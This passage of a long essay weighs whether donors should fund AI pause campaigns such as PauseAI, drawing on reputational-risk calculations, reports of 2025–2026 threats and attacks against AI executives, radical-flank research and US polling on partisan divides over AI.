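A better reply comes from McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, which found that even people who had applied to join often dropped out if they had no friends going. Turnout can therefore be small even when beliefs are strong, if nobody has asked people to join. Asking takes time, and PauseAI reports that some early local groups collapsed because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away. A salary can solve that kind of problem. The French chapter, which has paid staff, launched ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. But it may have been able to hire because it was already popular, so its growth doesn't prove that paying staff would revive a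 weak chapter.

The reply shows that hidden demand could exist, and PauseAI's 200 monthly applicants are some evidence that it does. The number of applicants still active six months later would be better evidence. A funder could also pick ten cities at random from a list of twenty, pay for an organizer in each, and compare turnout with the other ten after a year. At the average salary in PauseAI US's 2024 budget, that would cost less than $1 million. Until someone runs a test like this, the claim that money is the main obstacle will remain the weakest of the five premises.

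### If the campaign never wins a pause

Many people in AI safety think a pause is politically impossible. Michael Dickens, a donor to both PauseAI and PauseAI US who publishes reviews of AI safety groups, largely agrees. In late 2025 he wrote that he didn't think the plan would work, but that "it's less bad than anything else I've heard." He doubts that alignment researchers will learn how to prevent extinction, and he doesn't think anybody knows how to write milder regulations that would prevent it. He therefore prefers a global ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it is safe. He puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50 percent and expects that if humanity survives, it will mostly be through luck.

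This argument answers people who reject a pause as unrealistic while hoping for something equally unrealistic. But it depends on which unlikely option has the better chance of working, and Dickens admits that he has no strong argument for his ranking. A reader who thinks technical research has even a modest chance of success could accept everything he says about politics and still fund the research.

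Elmore makes a different argument, that a pause campaign can be worthwhile without winning a pause. She thinks it helps "at all doses" and complains that effective altruists treat it as a last desperate gamble. She relies on the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. If outside audits are the strictest proposal in a debate, they look extreme and the compromise is something weaker. Once a visible group demands a complete halt, a legislator can present audits as the compromise. Companies may also accept audits more readily if they fear that refusing will lead to something worse.

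The campaign could then go twenty years without winning its own demand and still help pass laws on whistleblowers, reporting or the monitoring of large computing clusters. Dickens supports several such measures partly because they would make a later halt easier. For example, reporting requirements would expose dangerous behavior by companies, and a government can more easily shut down computing power if it knows where it is.

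This works only if legislators take the demand seriously enough to compare other proposals with it. Opponents can also use the comparison against audits by claiming that they are the first step toward the halt that protesters want. In September 2026, Dario Amodei was careful to distinguish his own proposal from a pause, as this theory would predict of someone seeking the middle ground. But Trump rejected both, so being the moderate option was not enough.

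PauseAI is not entirely comfortable in this role. Da Rui and Fournes leave it to more radical activists to stretch the Overton window and want PauseAI to look solution-oriented and mainstream. A group can look moderate next to people who blockade offices and still look radical next to people who draft audit rules. But the more PauseAI makes a pause look like common sense, the less audits benefit from the comparison, which PauseAI would presumably be happy to accept.

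### The argument from neglect

Even donors who think research matters more have a further reason to consider funding organizing. Extra money usually achieves less in a well-funded field, because the best projects were funded first. Dickens applied this reasoning to another cause, the effects of advanced AI on animals. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI that serves humans well would still be bad for animals. Work on that problem gets far less than 20 percent as much money as the rest of AI safety, so an additional dollar may do more good there. He suggested that the value of extra money "maybe" falls in proportion to the amount already spent.

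Suppose donors spend $150 million a year on research and $1 million on organizing pause campaigns, and that doubling either budget would do the same amount of good. The next dollar would then do 150 times as much good in organizing. Even if doubling the organizing budget did only a fiftieth as much good as doubling the research budget, the next dollar would still do three times as much good in organizing. The figures are illustrative, but by this reasoning someone can consider research far more valuable overall and still give to PauseAI.

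The calculation assumes that the first dollars in a field do the most good, which may be wrong for a protest movement. Da Rui and Fournes say that politicians respond to a constituency they can "see and count". If so, a movement with only a few hundred members may have almost no effect until it grows to some minimum size. A donor who believes this should give either a large amount or nothing, because a small grant would sustain the movement at a size politicians can ignore.

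The calculation also assumes that the available groups can spend the money well. PauseAI's largest proposed budget, about $3.5 million a year, is more than 17 times its average annual spending so far, and its executive team is new. The Center for AI Policy grew much less than that and still got into serious trouble by hiring too quickly. Gates acknowledges that turning money into results takes time, and also thinks the time left to slow AI down is probably short. Those beliefs are a reason to give soon, but also to doubt that a group that must grow quickly can use everything it gets.

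Established organizations can struggle with public campaigns too. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, launched an advertising campaign about superintelligence, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but objected that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it might kill everyone. rcc argued that it would persuade viewers only that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. Neither had data, but a shortage of donor-funded advertisements would not make a poor one effective.

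A lack of funding can also suggest that a project is weak, if several careful funders have studied it and turned it down. But Elmore says Open Philanthropy refused even to explore a pause. If that is true, the lack of funding is little evidence against pause campaigns, because Open Philanthropy never considered the idea.

The argument fails most seriously if organizing does harm. PauseAI lists among its own dangers that it may draw money and attention away from better projects, and it admits that this would be hard to observe. Protest could also make officials less willing to listen to other safety groups, or turn one party against regulation. A shortage of money makes the next dollar more valuable only if that dollar does some good. If organizing made good laws less likely on balance, funders would have been right to stay away, and a donor who filled the gap would be making things worse.

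## Whether funding protest would damage funders and their other grantees

If protests do harm, much of it could fall on people who have never attended one. A funder that supports a protest group usually also supports research teams, training programs and policy institutes. If someone connected with the protest group does something frightening or illegal, officials and journalists may think less of the funder, and then of everyone else it funds. A researcher who advises a Senate committee could lose that role because of a march she knew nothing about. Leicht had this danger in mind when he warned about "perceived crackpot protesters", as Transformer reported.

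Effective altruism has already suffered reputational damage by association, though from a donor rather than a grantee. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's largest donors until FTX collapsed in 2022. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), his fraud conviction hurt the whole movement's reputation. In October 2026 Wang was still citing the $17.9 million that Longview Philanthropy had received from Bankman-Fried's fund, so guilt by association can evidently last for years, at least after a scandal that large.

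### A small risk to a large portfolio

A simple calculation shows why a large funder might refuse a protest grant that it considers excellent. Suppose it already gives $350 million a year to AI safety, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. It has another $1 million to give, and it believes a protest group would do twice as much good with the money as its usual grantees. Choosing the protest group then gains the equivalent of $1 million in ordinary grants. But suppose the choice also creates a 5 percent chance of a scandal that makes all the other grants 10 percent less effective for a year. The expected loss is:

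0.05 × 0.10 × $350 million = $1.75 million

The funder should refuse, even though the group is twice as good as the alternatives and will probably never cause a scandal. The grant would break even if the chance of a scandal were about 2.9 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | Expected loss | Chance of scandal at which the grant breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.75 million | 2.9% |
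| The damage lasts three years | $5.25 million | 1% |
| The damage reaches only $50 million of policy work | $250,000 | 20% |
| The protest grant is $100,000 | $1.75 million | 0.3% |
| The funder has only $10 million in other grants | $50,000 | 100% |

The probabilities and the 10 percent are invented, and nobody has good data for either. The table still shows which questions matter, including how much of the portfolio a scandal could affect. A scandal would not change the results of a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, but a policy group that depends on the trust of congressional offices could lose much of its value. A funder that multiplies the risk by its whole budget is therefore probably overestimating the damage.

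The size of the protest grant hardly affects the possible damage. A newspaper can name a donor who gave $100,000 as easily as one who gave $1 million, but the smaller grant pays for a tenth as much organizing. A large funder worried about its reputation should therefore be especially reluctant to make small grants to protest groups. A donor with few other grantees has much less to lose, which is a reason for individuals and specialized funds to pay for protest while large, diversified funders stay out. This arrangement works only if there are enough such individuals and specialized funds.

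The chance in the formula has to be the extra chance of damage that the grant creates. If opponents would attack the funder anyway, the grant isn't responsible for that damage. The formula also leaves out any benefit to the other grantees. In the starting case, the expected loss is half a percent of the value of the other grants. A visible protest movement would cancel that loss if it made those grants half a percent more effective, perhaps because officials became more willing to talk to moderate experts.

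### Threats and violence, 2025–2026

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. According to Transformer, Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI later said it had removed both its founders from the group in 2025.

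Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had earlier "kicked them out" of her own group, so her organization could point to a real separation. But PauseAI had organized a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI accused of the threats, so a hostile writer could still have connected PauseAI's donors to him.

Five months later, on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over a fence at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering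 from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The article mentions no accusation against a campaign group.

Police suspected that he might have had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout. They had not identified her, and the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

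Most of what is known about his contact with campaigners comes from the campaigners themselves. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the group, attended no events and received no support. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as usual when banning a user, and stopped once the group realized that investigators might want them. Stop AI said that he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and posted nothing more after someone told him it would. KRDO reported that he had also talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of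 killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

These links are very weak, but they drew the groups into the news. Some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". Elmore was traveling to Washington that week for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about a firebombing instead. Goldman's article about the two groups also identified the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as PauseAI's largest single funder. The feared damage would start this way, with a donor being named in a story about an attack by a man who had merely used a chat server.

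Fortune (2026) reported that FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, condemned the violence on the day of the attack. A month later FLI published its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US. It may have decided on the grant before April, but it evidently didn't think the attack had made the association too damaging to announce. This is useful evidence, but it comes from only one funder, and a few years without a disaster are too few to show whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

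The blame also spread well beyond protest. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who maps AI safety funding, told Goldman that young and anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence." She blamed "prominent AI doomers" and named the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, spoke of "incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI generally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If critics object to the claim that AI could kill everyone, a funder can't escape the criticism by refusing to pay for marches, because many of the researchers it funds make the same claim.

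Communications work that has nothing to do with protest groups can create the same problem. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Transformer reported that the center soon parted ways with him after learning he had earlier said the "proper reaction" to AI risk was to burn down AI labs.

PauseAI argues that peaceful organizing makes violence less likely, because frightened people without a movement will act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same point to Goldman. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, in a few cases, extremism, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups. But Moreno-Gama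 had found both groups' forums and still did not choose peaceful protest. This benefit is as hard to measure as the risk, because nobody can count the people who were talked out of violence.

### How radical groups affect moderate ones

Research on other movements gives better evidence about whether people hold moderate groups responsible for extreme ones. The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a movement's most extreme groups do to its moderates. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major US civil rights organizations in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found that radical action had helped moderate groups. His evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns money, but it is hard to establish causes from historical records. For example, radicals may become active when moderates are already succeeding.

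Experiments can avoid this problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments in the United States. In each, participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, so some people read about a group with radical demands and peaceful tactics, and others about the reverse.

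The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, poured animals' blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Participants liked these activists less than peaceful ones, but those who read about the radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 among those who read about peaceful tactics.

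In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups. This time the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates was 73.15 out of 100 after radical tactics and 69.31 after peaceful ones, and people were also more willing to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event. In both experiments the difference in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary), which is a small effect in the opposite direction from the one funders fear.

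The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, so people identified with it more. Radical tactics produced this contrast much more reliably than radical demands did. In the climate experiment, radical demands had no significant effect on any measure of how people saw the moderates. Simpson and colleagues also did not find that radical tactics reduced support for the movement's broader aims.

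The researchers acknowledge that the design of their experiments made this result more likely. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made it easier to contrast them. Someone who hears about a firebombing in April and meets a policy researcher in June may remember only that the attacker and the researcher were both worried about AI.

Social Change Lab tested the effect in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the disruption, and published the results in 2024. Within two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, and to support it more.

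This study is more realistic than an experiment with invented groups, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protests, and people who began paying attention to climate news that fortnight might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway. Friends of the Earth was also a household name with its own history. Few people could name a moderate AI safety organization, so the public may be less likely to see such an organization as distinct from the protesters.

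The strongest evidence on the other side comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people, which compared a control condition with four actions: a peaceful march, occupying an office building, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops. There was no sign that moderates benefited.

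Two smaller studies fall between these results. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reports that a team including a researcher named Nylund tested reactions to climate protests on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint put people off the activists, but the team found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement. With so few participants, the team could easily have missed a small loss that would show up among 8,001, so the French result deserves more weight on whether extreme tactics damage the cause as a whole. The studies found that extreme tactics make the people who use them less popular, but their findings differ on how the tactics affect support for the rest of the movement.

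Insulate Britain was unpopular but may still have helped its cause. In September 2021 it began blocking major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked this, and the group concluded that its direct action had failed. Yet mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the following months, according to Social Change Lab's figures in Energy Monitor. Transformer reported that Social Change Lab also credits the protests with giving moderate groups an opening that led to policy changes. But energy prices rose steeply in Britain during the same period, which would have made insulation a bigger story even without the protests.

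### What separates helpful flanks from harmful ones

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help everyone by making an issue more prominent, but that violence can leave the whole movement "tarnished". Her distinction is sensible, but the experiments don't fully support it. In the American climate study, the moderates gained even though the radicals threw stones at people's cars, while the French study found damage from actions that hurt nobody.

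Whether people see the groups as separate may matter more. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates should benefit more if they publicly distance themselves from the radicals. They also expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly become harm, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are one or work closely together.

A shared funder would help opponents do that. The invented groups in the experiments had no donor in common, and Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were plainly different organizations. This research suggests that protest needn't hurt moderates, but it doesn't show what happens when a newspaper reveals that the same foundation pays for a blockade and a policy institute, so a funder that wants to support both can't take reassurance from it.

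PauseAI's demand is radical, however, but its tactics, which mattered most in these experiments, are moderate. It marches legally, lobbies and collects signatures, much like the moderate group in the climate experiment, which lobbied governments, held peaceful demonstrations and sponsored petitions. By that comparison, Stop AI is the radical flank, and PauseAI is one of the groups it might help or harm. A funder worried about protest in general should look at a group's conduct rather than its demands, and could make a grant conditional on the group obeying the law and publicly disowning threats.

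Stop AI's conduct has also made it easy to distinguish from the large funders. In February 2025 one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted both the speaker and the audience. This hostility to the funders' own community makes it hard to portray Stop AI as their creation, but a funder that gave it money would lose that protection.

### Whether staying away protected funders

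Large funders have faced these accusations even though they have mostly avoided protest. In a November 2025 post, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, claimed that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by effective altruist billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors and identified Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as by far the largest donor. His post came before the lockdown at OpenAI and five months before the attack on Altman's home.

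Sacks's evidence was poor. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to show the effect of philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

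The attacks became official in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Altman and others called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, as Forlini reported. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". The complaints that Scribner describes were about regulation, ideology and losing to China. They were a response to the heads of the leading AI companies, who have little to do with street protest.

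The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, attacked the inside strategy in even more detail. In October Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. His main evidence concerned "Pacing the Frontier", the July open letter signed by AI company employees, which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organize. Wang noted that Page Hedley, a Guidelight leader, had been a director at Longview and now advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These connections show that people in a small field know each other, but they are weak evidence of a plot. Wang's accusation still covered Encode, one of the groups Leicht had recommended as an alternative to a mass movement.

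Criticism also came from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly went to other effective altruists. Avoiding protest groups could not have answered that complaint, though funding more people outside the movement might have. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that by November the movement was trying to "tell its own story" in response to accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior.

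Caution may have done very little to protect the funders. Their critics objected to the size of their fortunes, their beliefs about extinction and their support for regulation, none of which depended on protest grants. FLI, which did pay for protest, offers a rough comparison. Weiss-Blatt's list of leading donors included Vitalik Buterin, the source of most of FLI's wealth, but Sacks singled out Moskovitz, whose foundation had not funded protest. Moskovitz gives much more money, which probably explains the difference, but funding PauseAI still didn't make FLI the critics' main target.

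The attacks may also be less damaging than they seem. According to Forlini, public concern about AI seems to have grown after the administration's campaign began. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to start effective altruism, replied that most people familiar with its ideas support it (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). This is only slightly reassuring, because people who know a movement well are more likely to have been sympathetic to begin with. A policy group that needs a meeting at the Pentagon also gains little from being popular elsewhere.

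The other reading is that funding protest would have made the attacks worse. If Coefficient Giving had been PauseAI's main donor in April 2026, the officials who denounced effective altruism that September could have said that the movement's largest funder paid for a group whose chat server a suspected firebomber had used. The claim would have been literally true but misleading. The funding could also have given a hostile administration a pretext to investigate, which would harm a foundation more than an unfriendly article would. Open Philanthropy's description of its work as thoughtful and nonpartisan would have been harder to defend, and paying organizers would have lent some support to the charge that public opposition was artificial.

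Both readings fit the events, but they change the earlier calculation in opposite directions. If the political attacks have already done most of the damage a scandal could do, a link to protest might make the other grants only 2 percent less effective instead of 10 percent. The expected loss from the $1 million grant would then fall from $1.75 million to $350,000, and the funder should make the grant. If hostile officials are instead searching for a scandal, the chance of one might rise from 5 percent to 20 percent while the damage stays at 10 percent. The expected loss would then rise to $7 million, and the funder should refuse.

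The first set of numbers seems more accurate for ordinary bad publicity, since critics found plenty to say without protesters' involvement. The second is more plausible for violence, because a grant to a group with even a slight connection to an attacker would give critics a link between the funder and violence, which they don't yet have. That risk is a reason to be very careful about which groups to support and how they handle threats, but a much weaker reason to refuse every lawful protest group, particularly for a funder whose other grants go mostly to technical research.

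## Whether public campaigning would divide opinion by party

A protest campaign could also do harm by making AI safety one party's cause, even if its funder's reputation did not suffer. Both supporters and opponents of protest fear this. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that some opponents of public involvement are dismissive of ordinary people, but that others more reasonably worry that the issue will become "really polarized". Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, said that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners "need to avoid this outcome at all costs."

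An issue is polarized when opinion on it divides along party lines. A law on such an issue can usually pass only while the party that wants it holds power, and the other party may repeal it after winning. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules, and the Trump administration rescinded it. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but Congress also reverses laws. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025, each time without any votes from the other party.

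One party could hardly win a pause alone, because pause campaigners usually want a treaty, and the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

### How climate change became a party issue

In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Most of the gap opened because Democrats became more convinced, while belief among Republicans fell slightly.

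The usual explanation is that voters follow signals from party leaders, called cues. Most people don't have time to study carbon taxes, so they rely on politicians they already trust. When leaders of both parties say similar things, their voters have little reason to divide. Once the leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely notice first and take their party's position. The political scientist John Zaller set out this account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

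Voters can also react against the other party's leaders. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change and found that it carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. They concluded that Republican voters had become skeptical largely in reaction to Democrats. If the same thing happened with AI, Republican voters might turn against a pause because Democrats had become its best-known supporters, even if Republican leaders never attacked it.

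### What each party's voters think about AI

Worry about AI is common in both parties. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Sixty-four percent, including majorities of both parties, thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on protecting the environment.

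Support for a pause depends on which other options a poll offers. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what US companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", which is close to PauseAI's demand, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Many people who prefer a pause to carrying on would probably choose a slowdown if offered one, so campaigners can't count every worried voter as a supporter of a pause.

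The size of the party gap also depends on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society and described it as "a relatively nonpartisan issue." But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey for *The Economist*, Democrats were much more likely to call the risks "very serious." The table below adds results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, and from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

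| Opinion | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July | 85% | 84% | 1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | March | 59% | 52% | 7 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
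| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 | Landymore |
| Developers should pause now | September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 | Landymore |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | March | 88% | 59% | 29 | Quinnipiac University Poll |

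The parties are closest when a question allows people to express mild concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but only 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. People who are very concerned are the most likely to march or call a senator, so an AI safety movement that recruited them would probably attract more Democrats than Republicans, even if it tried to be neutral.

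The largest gap in the table probably overstates the disagreement about AI. With a Republican in the White House, answers about whether the government is doing enough partly reflect opinions of Trump. Even so, 59 percent of Republicans said it wasn't doing enough. A pause is also more popular among Trump's voters than his own position suggests. In the *Politico* poll, 44 percent of them wanted to pause and 40 percent wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

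A treaty may divide the parties more than a pause does. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Pause campaigners rely on international agreement to answer the objection that China would overtake the United States, so they can't easily drop the idea to please Republicans.

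### How the gap has changed

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Mahoning Matters. By June 2025 the figures were 50 percent and 51 percent, according to Pew Research Center (2025). In nearly all the 2026 polls in the table, Democrats were more worried, though differences in question wording may account for some of the change.

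Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that 50 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked the same question in the same words eleven months later, the figures were 59 percent and 52 percent. The gap between the parties grew from four points to seven, which could easily be chance. Worry rose in both parties, which is more encouraging for campaigners than the climate precedent, where Republican belief fell.

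Party differences on other questions changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. Voters commonly trust the government less when the other party runs it. The new administration had also championed the AI industry, so both changes fit the theory that voters follow party leaders.

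Protest is a poor explanation for these shifts, since the PauseAI groups were too small for their marches to have changed many voters' minds.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a *New York Times*/Siena poll earlier that month gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

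Many Republican voters also seem unsure what their party's position is. *Trump and AI* surveyed people on September 15 and 16, two days after Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown. Almost every Republican had an opinion of his presidency, and 77 percent approved of it. But only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. If voters do follow party leaders, a long campaign by Trump would be most likely to move those undecided Republicans.

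### What could widen it

AI safety is easy to portray as a left-wing cause. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. Dustin Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, and Good Ventures has only partly reversed its withdrawal of funding from Republican-leaning think tanks. A funder that wants to avoid polarization could do more about this imbalance than about protest by funding conservative policy groups, which give Republican politicians advisers they already trust.

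Trump officials' attacks on effective altruism are a more direct signal to Republican voters. Forlini reported concern that the attacks could undo the common ground forming on AI rules. Two weeks after they began, a majority of Republicans in an AP-NORC poll still said AI was developing too fast, though a single poll can't show whether that share had fallen since August.

Congress has begun to send partisan signals too. In September, the parties' leaders in the House took opposite sides on an AI slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the bills to ban data centers and superintelligence, is perhaps the best-known politician on the American left. If Merkley and Stecula's account applies to AI, his support could put off Republicans whatever the bills contain. But Republicans have also heard warnings about AI from their own side, including from Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

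Evidence from the 2026 campaigns is mixed. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centers became prominent in major races. That gave candidates a reason to take sides. But the industry campaigned against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary, so voters couldn't learn from that race that one party was for AI safety and the other against it.

Alliances with left-wing protest groups could strengthen the association. On December 5, 2026, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protest, and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London to Downing Street, carrying giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and demanding state controls on AI and data center growth (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had held its own rally, which drew about 1,000 people by its account, more than three times as many as its London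 march in February. Television viewers might not realize that the two events were separate. A march in London probably has little effect on American voters, but a similar alliance in Washington would make it harder for a Republican senator to appear beside PauseAI US.

Campaigners have also built coalitions that cross party lines. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also signed. This is evidence that a pause group can share a platform with conservatives, but unions and progressive groups clearly outnumber conservative ones among the 42 organizations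 whose logos appear at the top of the declaration.

Bannon and Susan Rice, an official in the Obama and Biden administrations, both signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. Well-known signers like these may do more to keep an issue bipartisan than a list of organizations, because voters take cues from people they recognize. De Simone's insistence on bipartisan messages should help, but PauseAI US can't control which politicians adopt its demand.

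### Protest, attention or party leaders

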